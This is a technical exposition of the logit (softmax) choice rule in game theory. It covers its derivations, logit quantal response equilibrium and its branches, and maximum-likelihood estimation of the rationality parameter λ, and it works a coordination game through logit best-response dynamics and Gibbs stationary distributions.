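# Logit quantal response and logit best-response dynamics: stationary distributions and maximum-likelihood estimation of the rationality parameter

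## Logit choice, repeated revision and maximum likelihood

The logit choice rule describes people who choose better options more often than worse ones. The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly payoffs affect the choice. At λ = 0 a person picks uniformly at random, and at very large λ the person almost always picks the best option. In games, where each player's payoff depends on what the others do, the rule leads to two different predictions, depending on what players respond to. In logit quantal response equilibrium (logit QRE), they respond to the others' true average behaviour. In logit best-response dynamics, they repeatedly revise their actions in response to the actions they have just seen, which produces a long-run distribution over joint actions. Both predictions depend on λ, which researchers usually estimate from observed play by maximum likelihood.

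Psychologists call the formula the Luce choice rule, and econometricians call it the multinomial logit model. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats the two as equivalent and notes that neuroscientists fit the same formula under the name "softmax function". In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, the formula is the default model of random choice and is often called Boltzmann rationality (Pitis, 2026, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*). The parameter λ is also called precision, inverse temperature or inverse noise, and is sometimes written as β.

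### The coordination game

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every joint action (a combination of one action per player). For example, suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. The first number in each cell of the table is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
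|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is an action whose payoff is at least as high as that of any other action, given what the other players do. The best response to A is A, with a payoff of 2 instead of 0, and the best response to B is B, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over the player's own actions.

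In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The coordination game has three such equilibria: both players choose A, both choose B, or both randomise. If the other player chooses A with probability q, the expected payoff is 2q from A and 1 − q from B, and these are equal at q = 1/3. So when each player chooses A with probability 1/3, both are indifferent between the two actions, and the mixture is an equilibrium. Each player's expected payoff is then 2/3, less than in either of the other two equilibria.

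In a Nash equilibrium, players never make mistakes. If both players choose A in equilibrium, a single B in the data contradicts the prediction, however much or little the player lost by choosing it. The logit rule gives every action a positive probability and makes a mistake less likely the more it lowers the player's payoff.

### The logit rule and the meaning of λ

Write u(a) for the payoff that a player expects from action a. Under the logit rule the player chooses a with probability

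P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions b, including a itself. With two actions, as Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, show, this reduces to the logistic function of the payoff difference:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(u(A) − u(B)))).

In the coordination game, a player who faces A gets 2 from choosing A and 0 from choosing B. At λ = 1, this player chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881. A player who faces B gets 0 from A and 1 from B, and chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(1)) = 0.269. Mistakenly answering A with B lowers the payoff by 2 and happens 12% of the time, while mistakenly answering B with A lowers it by 1 and happens 27% of the time. Other values of λ give the following probabilities of choosing A.

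| λ | Facing A | Facing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 1.000 (rounded) | 0.007 |

Logit choice probabilities depend only on the payoff differences between a player's actions. If an experimenter pays each player 10 for turning up, every exponential in the formula gains the same factor exp(10λ), which cancels. A bonus that depends only on the other player's action also cancels, because it is the same whichever action the player takes.

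Multiplying every payoff by a constant changes the choice probabilities unless λ changes too. The product λu(a) must be a pure number, so λ is measured in units of one over payoff. A λ of 1 per dollar is the same as 0.01 for each cent. If the experimenter doubles every payoff and λ stays at 1, a player who faces A chooses A with probability 0.982, the same as if payoffs had not changed and λ had risen to 2. Choices therefore identify only the product of λ and the payoff scale, and Pitis concludes that any claim about the "right" value of λ is meaningless until someone fixes that scale. An estimate of 3 from one experiment and 0.5 from another may describe the same behaviour if the two experiments measure payoffs in different currencies.

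### Where the rule comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 from independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom that requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever other options are available. Each option then has a positive weight, and people choose it with probability proportional to that weight. Linking weights to payoffs takes one more step, which Pitis sets out and traces to Luce. Suppose the odds of a over b depend only on the payoff difference d, through an increasing function ψ(d). The odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(λd), which give the logit rule.

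Daniel McFadden, an economist, made the rule a standard tool for analysing choice data, beginning with the work he set out in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). His derivation starts from people who always maximise, but whose payoffs contain a random part. The player sees u(a) + ε(a) for each action and takes the largest. The errors ε(a) may be miscalculations, or they may be real parts of the payoff that the analyst has left out of the model; Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, allow both readings. Let the errors be independent draws from an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution with mean zero:

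Pr(ε ≤ c) = exp(−k exp(−λc)), with k = exp(−0.577…).

If the error of action a is e and t = k exp(−λe), then a beats a rival b with probability exp(−t exp(λ(u(b) − u(a)))). Multiplying over all rivals and averaging over e gives the probability that a wins, which is the integral of exp(−t Σ exp(λ(u(b) − u(a)))) over t from zero to infinity, where the sum again includes a. This integral equals 1/Σ exp(λ(u(b) − u(a))), which is P(a). The standard deviation of each error is about 1.28/λ, so a large λ means small errors.

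The extreme-value distribution is used in econometrics mainly for analytical convenience, according to *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009). The choice is not arbitrary, though, since independent and identically distributed errors yield Luce's rule if and only if they follow this distribution, as McFadden (1976) reports in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (he calls it "Weibull").

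A different derivation has the player trade payoff against the effort of choosing precisely. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), measures how spread out a mixed strategy p is: it is zero when the player is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Let the player choose p to maximise

Σ p(a)u(a) + H(p)/λ.

Adding a multiplier ν for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, and setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero, gives u(a) − (log p(a) + 1)/λ − ν = 0. Hence log p(a) equals λu(a) plus a constant, and the logit rule follows. In the coordination game at λ = 1, a player who faces A and always answers A gets a total of 2. The logit mixture has a lower expected payoff, 1.762, but its entropy of 0.365 brings the total to 2.127. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, proves a more general version in which departing from a habitual way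 of acting lowers the player's total. When the habit is to choose uniformly at random, this gives the logit rule. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, derive the logit form from a similar idea, that a player must make an effort to avoid mistakes.

These arguments are weaker in a game with two actions than their number suggests. Luce's axiom does not restrict choices there, because there is no third option that could change the odds, and Pitis points out that any increasing function of the payoff difference would satisfy it. In the coordination game, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation as the extreme-value errors would give choice probabilities of 0.865 and 0.291 instead of 0.881 and 0.269. Few experiments are large enough to distinguish the two error distributions.

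With three or more actions, the axiom restricts choice probabilities, and sometimes the restriction is wrong. McFadden describes people who are indifferent between a pony and a bicycle and then learn that the bicycle also comes in another colour. One would expect half of them still to take the pony, but Luce's rule predicts a third. The same problem arises in a game if an analyst lists one action under two labels. At λ = 1, listing A twice alongside B raises the total probability of choosing A from 0.269 to 0.424. Anyone who applies the rule has to decide what counts as a separate action.

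### Repeated revision as a Markov chain

So far the player has faced a fixed opponent. When players respond to one another in turn, behaviour becomes a random process. In a line of people, for example, each person might respond by the logit rule, with λ = 1, to the action of the person just before. After an A, the next person chooses A with probability 0.881 and B with probability 0.119. After a B, these probabilities are 0.269 and 0.731.

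This is a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, where the chances of the next state depend on the current state and on nothing earlier. Here the state is the latest action. A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities for the states that one more step leaves unchanged. If x is the stationary probability of A, then

x = 0.881x + 0.269(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.269/(0.119 + 0.269) = 0.693. The table shows the probability of A after various numbers of steps.

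| Steps | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.433 |
| 5 | 0.719 | 0.633 |
| 10 | 0.695 | 0.688 |

The gap between the two columns shrinks by a factor of 0.612 at every step, so the starting point soon stops mattering. In *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2018) recall the general result that a chain with finitely many states has exactly one stationary distribution, and converges to it, if after some fixed number of steps it could be in any state from any start. The line of players meets this condition because the logit rule gives every action a positive probability at any finite λ.

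In the stationary distribution, the proportions of A and B hold steady even though people keep switching. In the long run, about 8.3% of steps go from A to B and another 8.3% from B to A. In logit best-response dynamics, the state is the joint action of all the players, so the coordination game has four states, while the line of people has only two.

### Likelihood and its maximum

Estimation infers λ from observed behaviour, whereas the sections above derived behaviour from a given λ. Suppose a player chooses between A and B ten times, independently each time, and picks A nine times and B once. Let p = 1/(1 + exp(−2λ)) be the logit probability of A. The probability of this sequence of choices is p⁹(1 − p). With the data fixed, this probability as a function of λ is the likelihood, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the λ that maximises it. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm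 of the likelihood, which peaks at the same λ and turns products into sums.

| λ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 0 | −6.93 |
| 0.5 | −4.13 |
| 1 | −3.27 |
| 1.10 | −3.25 |
| 2 | −4.18 |
| 3 | −6.02 |

The peak is at p = 0.9, which means λ = (log 9)/2, or about 1.10. The derivative of the log-likelihood is the total payoff of the actions the player chose minus the total that the logit rule predicts, so the estimate is the λ at which the two totals match. Here the player's choices had a total payoff of 18, which is also the expected total for ten choices with p = 0.9. McFadden notes that the log-likelihood is strictly concave for logit choice with given payoffs, so any peak a computer finds is the only one. This may not hold in a game, where the expected payoffs can change with λ.

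Ten choices give only an imprecise estimate of λ. The data are about 40% as likely at λ = 0.5 or λ = 2 as at the maximum-likelihood estimate. If the player had chosen A all ten times, the likelihood would have kept rising with λ, so no finite estimate would exist. The estimate would have been zero if the player had chosen A five times.

Researchers interpret such an estimate differently. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) treat noisy players as being in equilibrium, with each correctly allowing for the noise in everyone else's play. Auletta and colleagues, building on work by Lawrence Blume, treat noisy players as adjusting to one another's latest actions, and the stationary distribution describes their play in the long run. Sceptics argue that a good fit of either model shows little without further assumptions. Haile and colleagues proved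 a strong version of this for quantal response equilibrium, showing that an analyst who can freely choose the error distribution can match any pattern of play in which every action has positive probability.

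## Quantal response equilibrium: noisy players with correct beliefs

Adding noise to a Nash equilibrium is a simple way to allow for mistakes, but it ignores how each player's mistakes change the other's incentives. In the coordination game with λ = 1, take the equilibrium in which both players choose A. The logit response to an opponent who always chooses A is to choose A with probability 0.881. If the opponent instead chooses A with probability p, the expected advantage of A is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. This advantage falls from 2 at p = 1 to 1.642 at p = 0.881, and the logit response to the smaller advantage is 0.838. Repeating the step gives 0.820, then 0.811, and the process eventually settles at 0.804. Each player's error rate rises from 12% to 20% because the other player also makes errors.

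McKelvey and Palfrey therefore include the noise in the equilibrium, so that players respond to the others' actual, noisy behaviour. Players who ignored the noise would hold beliefs that experience kept contradicting. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, 2018) point out that equilibrium beliefs match behaviour, so players have nothing left to learn.

Noise can reverse the Nash prediction of how group size affects behavior. Goeree and his co-authors discuss a game in which everyone gets 0.80 if at least one person volunteers, and volunteering costs 0.20. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 12.5% in a group of 3 to 22% in a group of 12. In a laboratory experiment by Goeree, Holt and Smith, that chance fell steadily over the same range of group sizes. Logit QRE predicts a fall. Volunteering never lowers a player's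 expected payoff by more than 0.20, so at any fixed λ the probability that a player volunteers stays above some minimum, however large the group is. With enough players, somebody almost certainly volunteers. At λ = 10, for example, the chance that nobody volunteers falls from 12.5% in a group of 3 to about 6% in a group of 12.

### Definition and existence

Let πᵢ(a) be the probability that player i chooses action a, and let uᵢ(a, π) be the expected payoff from a when the other players randomise independently according to the profile π. A logit QRE is a profile that satisfies, for every player i and every action a,

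πᵢ(a) = exp(λuᵢ(a, π)) / Σ exp(λuᵢ(b, π)),

where the sum runs over all of player i's actions b. The unknown probabilities appear on both sides, because each player's behaviour affects the payoffs to which the others respond. Such a profile is a fixed point: putting it into the right-hand side returns the same profile. Players know each other's probabilities, but they do not know which action anyone is about to take.

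As with a single choice, the noise can reflect random changes in payoffs rather than mistakes. *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996) shows that quantal response equilibrium is equivalent to an equilibrium of a game in which random shocks change the players' payoffs and each player sees only their own shocks. In the coordination game at λ = 1, a player would then choose B only when the shocks favoured B by more than 1.412, the average advantage of A when p = 0.804. Shocks favour B by that much 19.6% of the time.

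At least one logit QRE exists for every game and every finite λ. The right-hand side of the equations maps each profile of mixed strategies continuously to another such profile. The set of these profiles is closed, bounded and convex, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the map has a fixed point, which is a logit QRE. With one unknown, a graph is enough to show this. In the coordination game at λ = 1, the logit response is 0.269 when p = 0, which is above p, and 0.881 when p = 1, which is below p. Because the response curve is continuous, it must cross the line where the response equals p.

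### The coordination game at λ = 1 and λ = 4

Both players in the coordination game choose A with the same probability in every logit QRE. If player 1 chose A more often than player 2, then A would be more attractive to player 2 than to player 1, and player 2 would choose it more often, which is a contradiction. The equilibrium equations therefore reduce to

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(3p − 1))).

At λ = 1 the only solution is p = 0.804. The right-hand side has slope 3λ times the response probability times one minus that probability, which is at most 3λ/4. At λ = 1 the slope is therefore at most 0.75, so the response curve is always flatter than the line of equality and can cross it only once. Both players choose A in 64.7% of plays, compared with 77.6% if each chose A with probability 0.881.

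At λ = 4 the response curve is steep enough to cross the line three times, at p = 0.9997, p = 0.235 and p = 0.024. In the highest solution, players almost always choose A because the others do, and in the lowest they almost always choose B for the same reason.

The middle solution is unstable under repeated response. Starting from p = 0.25, successive logit responses are 0.269, 0.316, 0.448 and 0.798, and converge to 0.9997. Starting from 0.22, they fall to 0.204, 0.175 and 0.130, and converge to 0.024. The middle solution also falls from 0.235 to 0.175 if the payoff when both choose A rises from 2 to 2.5, so players would choose A less often after it became more attractive. Goeree and colleagues find the same two properties in a coordination game about effort, and interpret the middle equilibrium as the boundary between starting points that lead to high effort and those that lead to low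 effort.

### Nash equilibrium as the limit

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that if a sequence of logit QREs converges as λ grows without bound, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose action a has a lower expected payoff than action b in the limit. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the profile, so far enough along the sequence the payoff gap is larger than some positive number d. The odds of a over b are then below exp(−λd), which goes to zero as λ grows. Players therefore use only best responses in the limit, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

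Some Nash equilibria are not limits of logit QREs. If the coordination game is changed so that both players get 0 when both choose B, both choosing B is still a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to A alone also gets 0. But the advantage of A is now 2p, which is positive because every logit player sometimes chooses A. Each player therefore chooses A more than half the time at every positive λ, so no sequence of logit QREs approaches the equilibrium where both choose B.

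### Branches and the number of equilibria

In the coordination game, the solutions change with λ as follows.

| λ | Principal branch | Second branch, upper part | Second branch, lower part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.804 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.980 | none | none |
| 3.113 | 0.998 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| 4 | 1.000 (rounded) | 0.235 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 1.000 (rounded) | 0.306 | 0.000 (rounded) |
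| Limit | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The principal branch starts from uniform play at λ = 0 and approaches the equilibrium in which both players choose A as λ increases. A second branch appears at λ = 3.113 and splits in two as λ increases, with one part approaching the equilibrium in which both choose B and the other approaching the mixed Nash equilibrium. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, describe the same two branches for a family of games that includes this one.

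Most games have a similar structure. With λ as an unknown alongside the action probabilities, the equilibrium conditions have one more unknown than equations. Except in games whose payoffs coincide in special ways, the solutions form smooth curves that do not cross and can end only at λ = 0 or as λ goes to infinity. Uniform play is the only solution at λ = 0, so exactly one curve starts there, and its other end must be a Nash equilibrium. Any other curve has both ends at infinite λ, so it joins two Nash equilibria and turns back at some finite λ.

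This also explains why the number of logit QREs at a given λ is generically odd, meaning odd outside those special cases. The principal branch begins at a lower λ and ends at a higher one, so it crosses the given value an odd number of times. Every other branch begins and ends at higher values, so it crosses an even number of times, possibly zero. The coordination game has one equilibrium below λ = 3.113, three above it, and two exactly at 3.113, where the second branch touches that value without crossing it.

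The principal branch has only one far end, so following it selects one Nash equilibrium, which need not be the one with the highest payoffs. Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, shows that in two-player games with two actions each, under a monotonicity condition, the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against an opponent who chooses each action with equal probability. James Bland's *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* uses a stag hunt in which U gives a player 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise, while D gives a fixed amount. If that amount is 3, D does better against such an opponent, because U gives only 2 on average. The principal branch therefore leads to both players choosing D, although both would get more if they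 chose U.

If the two coordinated outcomes pay the same, the principal branch selects neither. For example, when both A and B pay 1, uniform play is a logit QRE at every λ. At λ = 2, two curves of equilibria branch off from uniform play, one towards A and one towards B, and nothing in the model favours either. This is one of the special cases, and a small change in one payoff removes it.

A game can have several logit QREs even when it has only one Nash equilibrium. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, by Harris, McCallum and Harre, finds this in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 5 if the other cooperates but by only 0.1 if the other defects. At λ = 2, both players cooperate with probability 0.154 in one equilibrium. In two others,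 one player cooperates with probability 0.418 and the other with probability 0.013. The player who cooperates more often loses little by cooperating, because the other almost always defects. The other player faces a frequent cooperator and would lose about 2.1 on average by cooperating. The extra equilibria disappear when λ is large enough for even a loss of 0.1 to make cooperation rare.

### The own-payoff effect

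Logit QRE and Nash equilibrium also give different predictions about how players react to their own payoffs. The economist Jack Ochs ran an experiment in 1995 with an asymmetric version of matching pennies. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column chooses L | Column chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses U | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row chooses D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Row chooses U half the time and Column chooses L a fifth of the time. Row's mixture has to keep Column indifferent, so it depends only on Column's payoffs. If Row's payoff of 4 were 1 instead, Row would still choose U half the time, but Column would now choose L half the time. Many people find this odd because they expect Row to choose U more often when its payoff is higher.

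In logit QRE, Row does choose U more often. Column chooses L less than half the time only if R gives her the higher expected payoff, which requires Row to choose U more than half the time. The next table compares the two predictions at λ = 1 as Row's payoff at (U, L) changes.

| Row's payoff at U, L | Nash: U | Nash: L | Logit QRE: U | Logit QRE: L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
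| 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.590 | 0.455 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.722 | 0.391 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.894 | 0.313 |

The effect is largest at intermediate values of λ. When the payoff is 4, Row chooses U with probability 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.722 at λ = 1 and 0.568 at λ = 10, and the probability returns to 0.5 as λ goes to infinity. Bland and Turocy give a case that one can check by hand, in which λ = (7/3) log(5/2), or about 2.14, and the probabilities of U and L are exactly 5/7 and 2/7.

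In every logit QRE of this game with positive λ, the probability of U is above one half and the probability of L is between one fifth and one half. Data could therefore contradict the direction of the effect that the model predicts, though Haile and colleagues show that QRE imposes no such restriction if the error distribution can differ between actions. Row players in Ochs's experiment chose U more than half the time in each of the first three blocks of 16 periods, but less than half the time in the last four periods.

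### Computing the equilibria

A simple way to solve the equations is to guess a profile, compute the logit responses to it, and repeat. This works when λ is small because each round brings the profile closer to the solution. In the coordination game, it works from any starting point if λ is below 4/3. At λ = 4, the starting point determines the result, and the iteration finds the middle solution only if the first guess is exactly that solution.

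In Ochs's game at λ = 10, the method fails. Starting from uniform play, the responses soon cycle. Row almost always chooses U, Column reacts with R, Row switches to D, Column switches to L, and Row returns to U. The only solution, in which Row plays U with probability 0.568 and Column plays L with probability 0.205, lies inside this cycle, and the responses never approach it.

A predictor-corrector method avoids this problem by following a branch from a known point, usually uniform play at λ = 0. It alternates between two kinds of step:

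- The predictor step moves a short distance along the tangent to the curve. The derivatives of the equilibrium equations determine the tangent.
- The corrector step removes the resulting error with Newton's method, which replaces the equations with a linear approximation, solves that, and repeats until the error is small enough.

The method usually works with log-probabilities, because a step in ordinary probabilities can produce values below zero or above one. With two actions, write r = log p and s = log(1 − p). The coordination game then has two equations:

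r − s = λ(3 exp(r) − 1) and exp(r) + exp(s) = 1.

At λ = 0, both r and s equal log 0.5. As λ increases, r initially rises at a rate of 0.25 and s falls at the same rate. Following the tangent from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5 gives predicted probabilities of 0.567 for A and 0.441 for B, which add up to slightly more than one. With λ held at 0.5, one Newton correction changes the probability of A to 0.600, and a second changes it to 0.598, which is correct to three decimal places.

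Full versions of the method let λ change during the corrections as well and measure steps along the curve instead of in λ. Otherwise they could not get past a turning point, such as the one at λ = 3.113, where λ must reverse direction. They lengthen the step when the corrections converge quickly and shorten it when they do not. Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria*, a guide to a software package for game theory, notes that users therefore cannot choose in advance the λ values at which the program reports points on the branch. A separate function computes the equilibrium at a λ the user specifies.

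Starting from uniform play finds only the principal branch. To find another branch, Bland suggests starting at a very large λ near a known Nash equilibrium. In the coordination game, a program could start near the equilibrium in which both players choose B, follow the curve down to λ = 3.113, and continue to the mixed equilibrium. This method requires knowing a Nash equilibrium first, and finding one may be the harder problem.

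The principal branch leads to a Nash equilibrium, so a method that could quickly follow it to the end in every game would also find Nash equilibria quickly. Bland and Turocy cite a proof that finding one is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a class for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Deciding whether a game has a second Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, so searching all the branches is difficult too. These results concern the hardest games of a given size. Most experiments use small games with regular payoffs, and Bland and Turocy argue that the principal branch is practical to compute in larger games than researchers have often assumed. In their experience, most of the computing time goes into calculating how each action's expected payoff changes with the probability of every other action.

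## Logit dynamics when one player revises at a time

In logit QRE, players respond to the true probabilities of one another's actions, but the model does not explain how they learn these probabilities. In *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, Blume (1993) proposed a model in which players need not know anyone's mixed strategy or predict anyone's next move. Each player occupies a site on a lattice and interacts with only a few neighbours. At random moments, a player gets a chance to revise, sees what the neighbours are currently doing, and chooses by the logit rule as if they would go on doing it.

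Play keeps moving between joint actions because every revision is random, but in the long run each joint action takes up a fixed share of the time. These shares form the stationary distribution, which is the model's prediction. Auletta and colleagues propose it as a solution concept for games in general, partly because every game has exactly one. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) calls it the "logit equilibrium", which is easy to confuse with logit QRE.

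Only one player revises at each step. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm imagines that each player has an alarm clock that rings at random times, and revises when it rings. The chance that two clocks ring at the same instant is zero.

### The transition probabilities

Let x be the current joint action, and let qᵢ be the probability that player i is the next to revise. Every qᵢ is positive, and together they add up to one. If y differs from x only in player i's action, the probability of moving from x to y is

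P(x, y) = qᵢ exp(λuᵢ(y)) / Σ exp(λuᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ)),

where x₋ᵢ stands for the other players' current actions and the sum runs over player i's actions b. If x and y differ in the actions of two or more players, P(x, y) is zero. Play stays at x when the revising player chooses the same action again.

In the coordination game, AB means that player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B. If λ = 1 and both players are equally likely to revise, the transition probabilities are as follows.

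| From | To AA | To AB | To BA | To BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.881 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0 |
| AB | 0.440 | 0.194 | 0 | 0.366 |
| BA | 0.440 | 0 | 0.194 | 0.366 |
| BB | 0 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.731 |

At AB, for example, player 2 revises with probability one half and, when revising, switches to A with probability 0.881 because player 1 is playing A. The product of these probabilities is the 0.440 in the second row.

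### Why there is one stationary distribution

Moving from AA to BB takes at least two steps, because only one player revises at a time. Auletta and colleagues show that with n players, n steps can lead from any joint action to any other, because the players can revise in turn and each pick the required action. At any finite λ, the dynamics therefore meet the condition given earlier for having a unique stationary distribution and converging to it from any start.

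The coordination game shows why this condition is enough. At λ = 1, each of the four joint actions has a probability of at least 0.044 after two steps, whatever the start; the smallest probability is for going from AA to BB. Two steps are therefore equivalent to drawing a joint action uniformly at random with probability 4 × 0.044, or about 0.17, and otherwise choosing one in a way that may depend on the start. The uniform draw does not depend on the starting point, so after 2k steps the start still matters with probability at most 0.83 to the power k, which goes to zero.

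The distributions from any two starting points therefore converge to each other. There can be only one stationary distribution, because two different ones would have to converge while neither changed. The coordination game has three logit QREs at λ = 4, but its logit dynamics have only one stationary distribution there, as at every finite λ.

### Potential games and the Gibbs distribution

Finding the stationary distribution usually means solving a system of linear equations, one for each joint action, but for potential games there is a formula. A potential game has a function Φ of the joint action, called the potential. When one player alone changes action, Φ changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. In the coordination game, both players always get the same payoff, so Φ can be that payoff, which is 2 at AA, 1 at BB, and 0 at AB and BA.

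The stationary distribution of a potential game is the Gibbs distribution,

π(x) = exp(λΦ(x)) / Σ exp(λΦ(z)),

where the sum runs over all joint actions z. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (2026) credits Blume with making this connection explicit for games. The proof, which *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* attributes to the economist Peyton Young, uses a condition called detailed balance:

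π(x)P(x, y) = π(y)P(y, x) for every x and y.

Under this condition, steps from x to y are as frequent in the long run as steps from y to x. Summing both sides over all x gives Σ π(x)P(x, y) = π(y), so any distribution that satisfies detailed balance is stationary.

To check the condition for the Gibbs distribution, take two joint actions x and y that differ only in player i's action. The other players' actions are the same in both, so the transition probabilities P(x, y) and P(y, x) have the same denominator, and both contain the factor qᵢ. Dividing one by the other gives

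P(x, y)/P(y, x) = exp(λ(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x))) = exp(λ(Φ(y) − Φ(x))) = π(y)/π(x),

which is detailed balance. If x and y differ in the actions of two or more players, both transition probabilities are zero and the condition holds trivially.

In the coordination game at λ = 1, the weights are exp(2) = 7.389 for AA, exp(1) = 2.718 for BB, and 1 for each mismatch. Dividing by their sum, 12.107, gives probabilities of 0.610 for AA, 0.225 for BB, and 0.083 for each mismatch. Each player chooses A with probability 0.610 + 0.083 = 0.693. About 3.6% of steps go from AA to AB, and about 3.6% go from AB to AA.

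The factor qᵢ cancels in the proof, so the stationary distribution does not depend on how often each player revises. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) and *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) both note this. If player 1 revised nine times as often as player 2, the four probabilities would not change.

The result requires that a player's chance to revise not depend on the player's current action. Suppose players choosing B can revise twice as often as players choosing A, perhaps because they are less satisfied. They then leave B sooner, and the share of time at AA rises from 0.610 to 0.815.

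In a potential game, the stationary distribution also satisfies the logit rule: given the other player's current action, each player's action has the logit response probabilities. When player 2 is choosing A, player 1 is choosing A with probability 0.610/0.693 ≈ 0.881, which is the logit response to A. When player 2 is choosing B, that probability is 0.269, the logit response to B. An observer would therefore find this relation in a sample of joint actions, even without seeing any revisions.

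*Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* recalls that the Gibbs distribution has the largest entropy of all distributions with the same average potential. The Gibbs distribution also maximises the average potential plus 1/λ times the entropy, which is the objective of the single player who trades payoff against the effort of precision, with the potential in place of the payoff. In the long run, the players' separate revisions produce the same distribution as one logit decision-maker who chooses the whole joint action and receives the potential Φ as payoff.

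### Potentials written as costs

Some computer science papers define the potential with the opposite sign, so that it falls when a deviating player gains. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* does this, so its Gibbs distribution is proportional to exp(−λΦ), and the most likely joint actions have the lowest potential. This convention suits congestion games, where players share facilities such as roads and each facility costs more to use when more players use it.

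Auletta and colleagues analyse a congestion game with three players, each of whom chooses between a set of two facilities and a set of three. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which all three choose their smaller sets and another in which all three choose their larger sets. In the first, no facility is shared and each player's cost is 2, while in the second each player's cost is 5. The cost potential is 6 when everyone chooses the smaller set, 10 when one player chooses the larger set, and 12 when two or three do. At λ = 1, all three players choose their smaller sets 94% of the time, and their total cost averages 6.45, compared with 15 in the larger-set equilibrium. Even at λ = 0, when they choose at random, the average total is 13.5.

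### What happens as λ grows

In the coordination game, the stationary distribution changes with λ as follows.

| λ | AA | BB | Each mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.427 | 0.259 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.853 | 0.115 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.018 | 0.000 (rounded) |

As λ grows, the probability of BB rises slightly at first, because mismatches become rarer, and then falls. The odds of AA over BB are exp(λ). For any two joint actions in a potential game, the odds are exp(λ times the difference in potential), so as λ grows, all the probability moves to the joint actions with the highest potential. If several tie, they share it equally.

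According to *Population Games* (Blume 1995), every symmetric two-player, two-action game has a potential. In a coordination game of this kind, let g be a player's gain from choosing A instead of B when the other chooses A, and let h be the gain from choosing B instead of A when the other chooses B. The potential is then g at AA, h at BB, and 0 at AB and BA, so it is highest at AA exactly when g is larger than h. AA is risk-dominant under the same condition, because A earns (g − h)/2 more than B on average against an opponent who chooses each action half the time.

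The selected equilibrium may be worse for everyone than another equilibrium, as on the principal branch of logit QRE. In the stag hunt described earlier, a player gains 1 from answering U with U (4 instead of 3) but 3 from answering D with D (3 instead of 0). At λ = 1, both players choose D 81% of the time and both choose U 11% of the time. The share of time that both choose D approaches 100% as λ grows.

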